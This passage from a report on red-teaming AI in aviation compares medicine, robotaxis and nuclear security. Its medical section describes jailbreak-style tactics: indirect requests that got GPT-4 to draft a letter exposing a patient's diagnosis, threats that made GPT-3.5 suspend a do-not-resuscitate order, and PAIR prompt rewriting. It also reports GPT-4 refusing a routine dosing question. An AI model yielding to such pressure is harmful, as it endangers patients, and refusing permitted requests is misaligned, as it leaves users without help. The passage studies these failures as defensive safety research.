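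Based on the invented results so far, the checker qualifies for shadow operation once the engineer confirms it is isolated. It does not yet qualify for limited use, because nobody has tested whether controllers notice the new mark. Controllers don't see the display during shadow operation, so the simulator sessions would have to run alongside it to test this.

The criteria should be set early because people become attached to a project. A manager who has already announced a launch date may be tempted to accept a miss rate of 1.3 percent as close enough. The FAA's administrator named no benchmarks for expanding SMART, so outsiders could not judge whether the tool had met any. Criteria can still change for good reasons, such as an error in the original calculation, but the service should publish the old criteria, the new criteria and the reason for the change.

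### Who signs

Each person should sign only for what they know. The developer confirms that it has disclosed all relevant evidence, including failed tests. The red-team leader confirms that the report is accurate and lists what the team did not test, but does not confirm that the checker is safe. The head of safety at the air traffic service confirms that the evidence meets the criteria.

The executive responsible for the service's operations then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Where the law requires approval for a change to air traffic equipment, the regulator must agree too. The developer should not make the decision, because it gains from a sale and does not have to work with the product. Controllers who disagree should be able to attach their reasons to the approval, so that later reviewers can check whether the controllers were right.

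### What reopens the decision

An approval covers one version of the system under stated conditions, so a model update or a new type of traffic reopens the decision. The retest table agreed with the developer determines how much of the exercise to repeat.

Incident reports are essential, but they miss some failures. A controller will probably report a missed warning if two aircraft come close together, but one that causes no trouble may go unnoticed. The service therefore needs to keep listening to a random sample of readbacks after deployment. It should also store the audio, the software version and the checker's output so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also wants the workings of AI systems to be open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure.

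Suppose reviewers listen to about 40,000 readbacks every three months to collect 200 wrong ones. If the checker's true miss rate were 1 percent, they would expect it to miss two of the 200. The service could agree in advance to reopen the decision if the checker missed six or more. With a true miss rate of 1 percent, that would happen in only about 2 percent of quarters. If the miss rate had risen to 5 percent, it would happen in about 94 percent of quarters.

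The service should suspend the function at once if a missed warning contributes to two aircraft coming too close, or if the checker wrongly shows a conditional instruction as checked. These failures are too serious to wait for a change in the failure rate. The service should be able to suspend the function without the developer's agreement, and controllers should practise working without the checker so that switching it off does not create a new hazard.

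### The FAA's airport-security red team

A red team can find serious failures that never get fixed. After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the FAA set up a small team whose members posed as terrorists to test airport security. After the attacks of September 2001, Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, complained to the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees. The Department of Transportation investigated, and in March 2003 the Office reported that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team, creating a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

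Dzakovic went further in his testimony to the 9/11 Commission that May. He said that the team had breached security up to 90 percent of the time, that managers had told it not to write up its findings or retest airports with especially bad results, and that the FAA had begun to warn airports of tests in advance. These details are his allegations, and a finding of gross mismanagement does not establish that officials deliberately hid the results.

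It also doesn't establish that acting on the results would have prevented the attacks. The 9/11 Commission found that the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. Screeners who caught every forbidden item might still have let the hijackers' knives through. A red team that tests only whether staff apply the rules would miss a danger in the rules themselves.

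Weak screening was already public knowledge. In 2000 GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, told Congress that screeners had missed 13 percent of dangerous objects in FAA tests in 1978 and 20 percent in 1987. More findings might not have helped an organisation that was slow to act on the ones it had.

The FAA's team worked inside the agency responsible for overseeing airport security, so its findings could embarrass the managers who received them. A red team must be able to report to someone who has the power to act and does not run the programme under test. For the readback checker, the red team's leader could send every severe finding to the head of safety and the regulator on the same day. The service would have to reply in writing within 30 days, and the red team, not the service's managers, would choose what to retest.

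Even a written requirement can go unmet if nobody checks it. The FAA's cybersecurity strategy required the offices responsible for it to carry out monitoring, but GAO found that only one of the seven offices covered by this requirement could show it had done any. The FAA revised the strategy in March 2026, and the Department of Transportation agreed with GAO's recommendation to ensure the monitoring happens. For the readback checker, the regulator could check by asking twice a year for a list of overdue replies.

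### Red-teaming as reassurance

Critics suspect that organisations use red-teaming mainly to reassure the public. Majumdar and colleagues call it a "performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks and ranks the findings, fixes the problems and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. They also note that people have promoted red-teaming as a cure for many of AI's problems, although it is only a small part of what safety requires.

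The suspicion is reasonable. Suppose the air traffic service announced that nine experts had spent 12 sessions attacking the readback checker and that engineers had acted on every severe finding. Both statements could be true while the recogniser still invented missing conditions. The announcement would also leave out whether the experts had tested the checker on speech through oxygen masks, or whether controllers had stopped listening to readbacks.

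One way to tell whether a red-teaming exercise was only for reassurance is to ask what result would have stopped the launch. If no result would have, the exercise may still have improved the product, but it played no part in the decision to launch. Publishing the scope, results and decision rules lets outsiders ask the same question and see which hazards the team left out and whether the service followed its own criteria.

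A service can publish lenient criteria and then meet them easily, so controllers and the regulator should comment on the criteria before testing starts. The public report may need to omit details that would help an attacker, but the regulator should receive the full version. A developer that expects bad publicity may also choose a timid red team. The regulator could discourage this by approving the team's members and asking how many planted faults they found.

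Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. If it accepts a risk, the published report should name the risk, the person who accepted it and the reason. For the readback checker, the report would list the conditions that the recogniser adds but nobody spoke, and the date by which the service will either fix the problem or withdraw the function.

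## How medicine, road vehicles and nuclear power compare

Other safety-critical fields have taken different approaches to red-teaming. Clinicians have looked for failures in language models without a regulator requiring it. The car industry has a standard for dangers that arise when nothing has broken, and US nuclear plants must defend against mock attacks.

### Clinicians testing language models

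*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed medical exercise. Its 80 participants included clinicians, students and engineers, and every table had at least one medical and one computing expert. The organisers asked for difficult but realistic prompts and ruled out artificial commands such as telling the model to act as a racist doctor.

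The participants wrote 376 prompts. The researchers ran them on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, then on GPT-4o in September 2024. They classified a response as "inappropriate" if it was unsafe, revealed private information, contained a factual error or showed bias.

| Model | Inappropriate responses to 376 prompts | Responses flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 (26%) | 27 |
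| GPT-4 | 62 (16%) | 14 |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 (18%) | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (20%) | 14 |

Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1 percent) were inappropriate, but only 71 (4.7 percent) were flagged as unsafe. The other inappropriate responses included much milder failures, such as GPT-4 refusing to suggest a dose of a common antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman.

Treatment plans had the lowest rate of inappropriate responses, at 16 percent, compared with 24 percent for fact-checking. But 7.4 percent of the treatment plans were unsafe, compared with 1.8 percent of the fact-checking responses. Ranking tasks by their overall rate of inappropriate responses would therefore have put the most dangerous task last.

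### What medical knowledge revealed

Some of the errors would be hard for a general tester to recognise. One prompt asked whether a woman with chest pain could be having a particular kind of heart attack if her heart trace did not show the usual sign. GPT-4 with internet access said no. A reviewer pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear.

In another case, GPT-4 cited three papers for its advice on pain. All three existed, but none supported the advice. A tester who checked only that the papers were real would have passed the answer.

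The participants also found that indirect requests could get around a model's caution. When asked whether it was appropriate to leave a patient's private information in a public place, the models answered no. But GPT-4 complied when a doctor asked it to draft a letter revealing a patient's brain cancer diagnosis, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace. An aviation team could test an assistant the same way by asking it to write the take-off briefing for an aircraft with ice on its wings, instead of asking whether the aircraft may take off.

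Pressure also changed GPT-3.5's response in a conversation where it played a cancer doctor whose patient had asked not to be resuscitated. A relative wanted the decision reversed, and the model at first proposed a review. When the relative threatened to sue, the model agreed to suspend the patient's instruction for the night.

Some participants changed only one detail of a prompt, such as the patient's race. The model included pain management in the plan for a White patient who had fallen but left it out for a Black patient who had fallen. The readback checker's team could similarly record speakers with different accents giving the same readback, then compare the checker's warnings.

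These examples show the value of medical knowledge, but without a separate group of general testers, the exercise cannot show how many more failures clinicians find. It also provides little evidence about disagreement among experts. Six medical students reviewed the participants' initial grades. Two students assessed each response, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that participants had different ideas of what was appropriate, but they don't report how often the reviewers disagreed. For the air traffic benchmark described earlier, researchers did measure agreement.

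### Updates, automation and a military exercise

Of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately, 81 (29 percent) produced an inappropriate response from at least one later version. The paper's abstract gives 21.5 percent, which is the share of all 376 prompts. Each prompt had three later versions in which to fail, and the models' answers vary from run to run, so neither figure shows how many answers a single update broke. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat old tests after an update.

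All four models are now out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current products. Like other red-team results, they also do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review that found red-teaming in seven of its included studies, repeats the 20.1 percent figure as the share of responses "in medical contexts" that were inappropriate. A reader could easily mistake that for the error rate a doctor should expect.

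Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a larger exercise on military medicine, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence conducted for the US Defense Department. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

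That is about four findings per participant, but the total doesn't show how safe the models were without the number of conversations and the severity of each finding. Several people may also have reported the same fault. The two fixed tasks do help, because engineers can relate each finding to a use the department is considering.

Automation can extend this work by varying prompts clinicians have written. *The PIEE Cycle*, a 2025 framework for red-teaming language models in clinical decisions, includes an example using Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which repeatedly rewrites a prompt to make it more effective. Feffer and colleagues also used PAIR in their experiment on red-team instructions, after the original prompts failed to produce harmful answers.

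A clinician still has to judge many of the results. In one of the framework's examples, someone claiming to be a senior surgeon wants to operate on a patient and says the patient's diabetes appears to be under control, although a blood test shows it is poorly controlled. GPT-4o replied that the decision was ultimately the surgeon's, but strongly encouraged putting safety first. A program could classify that answer as safe because it urges caution, or as unsafe because it leaves the decision to someone who has misread the test.

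Neither the ChatGPT exercise nor the military one had the power to take a model out of use. Chang, Farah and colleagues published their prompts and annotations so others could test new models. A regulator may be able to order a correction or recall of software sold as a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot that doctors use may fall outside medical device rules.

### Dangers without a fault

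ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with what the car industry calls the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, or when people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. For example, a camera in perfect condition may still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Other standards cover broken components and deliberate attacks.

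The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developer confirms that the vehicle still handles them | The developer changes the design or restricts where the vehicle may operate |
| **Unknown** | They cause no harm, but nobody has checked them | The developer searches for them in simulation, on test tracks, on roads and in service |

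Road vehicle engineers start by looking for triggering conditions, which are circumstances in which a design weakness can cause dangerous behaviour. They test the vehicle in these conditions, improve it and test again. They also search more widely for conditions nobody has thought of.

The aim is to make both unsafe groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can count the unknown unsafe scenarios directly, so the developer has to argue that few remain, based on how widely it searched and how rarely new problems still appear. The readback checker's failure with oxygen masks would start as an unknown unsafe scenario and become a known one once a pilot suggested testing it.

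### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, traffic in both directions generally has to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October after a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

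Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, so the car moved off while the bus's stop arm was still out.

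Staying out of a bus's way and predicting traffic are both sensible functions, and both were still working, but the way they interacted created the danger. A test of either function alone could have missed it, as could a test in which the bus pulled away after a few seconds. School bus drivers would know how long children can take to board, so they could have suggested testing a longer wait.

Waymo doesn't describe in its recall report what it tested before the August release. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that NHTSA asked Waymo to describe, by 20 January, its approach to safety around stopped school buses. No answer appears to be public.

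Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. But those 100 million miles came before the August release, which Waymo installed widely in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known failure to 22 September, after perhaps a week of widespread use.

The release may not explain every incident. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), a spokesperson for Atlanta's schools counts nine violations since May 2025 but does not date each one. Any that occurred before 20 August must have had another cause.

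### The repair that did not end the problem

Waymo's engineers found the cause of the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas. The city's school district reported five violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that the software update was in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the update didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

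A test of the software alone could miss errors by the remote workers who assist automated vehicles. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, and its software sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other cars also passed the bus while it was stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as a preliminary finding. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate vehicles.

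The car had stopped correctly and asked for help, but the remote worker's wrong answer caused an error. A useful test would measure how often remote workers give wrong answers when the picture is unclear or several cars need help at once.

In November, the school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson said the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Stopping during those hours would have narrowed the operational design domain and protected most children travelling to and from school, even if the repair didn't work. It would also have left people without rides, including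 many whose cars would never have met a school bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair, a software update, was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

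If most incidents happened after the update, the problem continued, but the update may still have made incidents less frequent. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 15 in the ten months after. Most would have happened after it, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.5. NHTSA can calculate the actual rates if it has the incident dates and the number of times Waymo cars encountered a stopped school bus.

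Waymo says its cars perform better than people around school buses, but this is hard to check. Cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and the district had counted 24 by Waymo cars by mid-January. These totals don't show whether a Waymo car or a human driver is more likely to pass a given bus illegally, because people drive far more of the city's cars.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

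Force-on-force exercises at US nuclear plants show how a red team can work when the law requires one, although they don't test AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first defines a design basis threat, the attacker that a plant must be able to resist. The public version includes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons, working in one or more teams, possibly with help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps some details secret, such as the number of attackers.

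A law passed in 2005 requires force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants at least once every three years. Planners study the site and choose target sets, which are groups of equipment whose combined loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A trained team then stages an attack, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and referees decide who has been hit and whether a simulated explosive would have worked. Other guards protect the plant during the exercise.

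The defence fails if the attackers could have destroyed or disabled a complete target set. The plant then has to correct serious weaknesses promptly and, if necessary, add protection in the meantime. Neither medical exercise had consequences like these.

The exercise also has limits. Plant staff know when the attack will come, because a surprise assault on armed guards could get someone killed, so the guards may be more alert than on an ordinary night. The exercise also tests only attacks within the design basis threat. The NRC left an attack with a large airliner out of that definition and deals with the danger through other requirements. A plant could pass every exercise and still be vulnerable to an attack outside the definition.

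The independence of the mock attackers has also been a problem. In 2004 the nuclear industry chose a security company to supply them, even though it also guarded many of the plants. The 2005 law told the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results. It also required a yearly report to Congress in public and classified versions.

For the readback checker, a regulator could define the attacker as one person with an aircraft-band transmitter, a copy of the controller's voice and a list of that day's flights, but no access to the air traffic service's buildings or network. Different teams could then test competing products against the same threat in an isolated simulator. The teams should also run some sessions outside this definition, because a real attacker may not be limited to it.

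In 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada published joint advice on AI in nuclear applications. They advised developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed, and to keep using established safety and security engineering where it applies. The advice is not a licensing rule, and it doesn't create an AI equivalent of the force-on-force exercise.

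### What transfers to aviation

| Field | Who tests | What counts as failure | What a test can safely reproduce | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (language models) | Clinicians and technical experts, often volunteers | Unsafe, false, biased or private content | Questions and invented patient records, but not a patient's reaction to bad treatment | Often only publication or advice to the developer |
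| Road vehicles | Mainly the developer | Unreasonable risk, or a breach of traffic law | Many situations in simulation and on closed tracks, but not every choice people make | A software change, a recall or an investigation |
| Nuclear security | A trained attacking team, under the regulator | Attackers could disable a complete target set | Movement and tactics at the real plant, but not live fire or explosions | Prompt correction and further inspection |
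| Aviation | Mainly the developer, with the regulator reviewing the evidence | A failure more likely than its severity allows, or an unmet safety requirement | Most flight conditions in simulators, but not all the habits people form in service | Redesign, restrictions or refusal of approval |

Several of these practices would work in aviation with little change. Domain experts and technical testers can form mixed teams, as they did in the ChatGPT exercise. Teams can change one detail at a time, keep searching for unknown conditions after launch, and define an attacker before testing security. A regulator with the power to demand repairs would help in any field.

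How far a team can rely on simulation depends on the field. Flight simulators reproduce an aircraft's movements and instruments well enough for pilots to practise emergencies in them. With invented medical notes, testers can find out whether a chatbot misses a drug allergy, but not whether a busy doctor would notice the mistake. In a parking lot, they can reproduce a school bus's lights and stop arm, but not the pressure on a remote worker answering requests from several driverless cars.

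Service experience is also more useful in some fields than in others. If a fleet drives two million miles a week, a fault that appears once every million miles should occur about twice a week, although someone still has to notice it. Real attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to estimate a failure rate this way. For the readback checker, wrong readbacks are common enough to count, but collecting a useful sample takes hundreds of hours. Controllers' recordings make it possible to find a missed error later, whereas there may be no record connecting a chatbot's bad advice to a patient's harm.

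Whether a person can prevent harm depends on how much time they have to act. A doctor may have minutes or hours to check a treatment plan, although Chang, Farah and colleagues found that many errors were subtle and took time to verify. A remote worker may have only seconds before a car moves, and the controller using the readback checker has only seconds to correct an aircraft that is about to descend too early.
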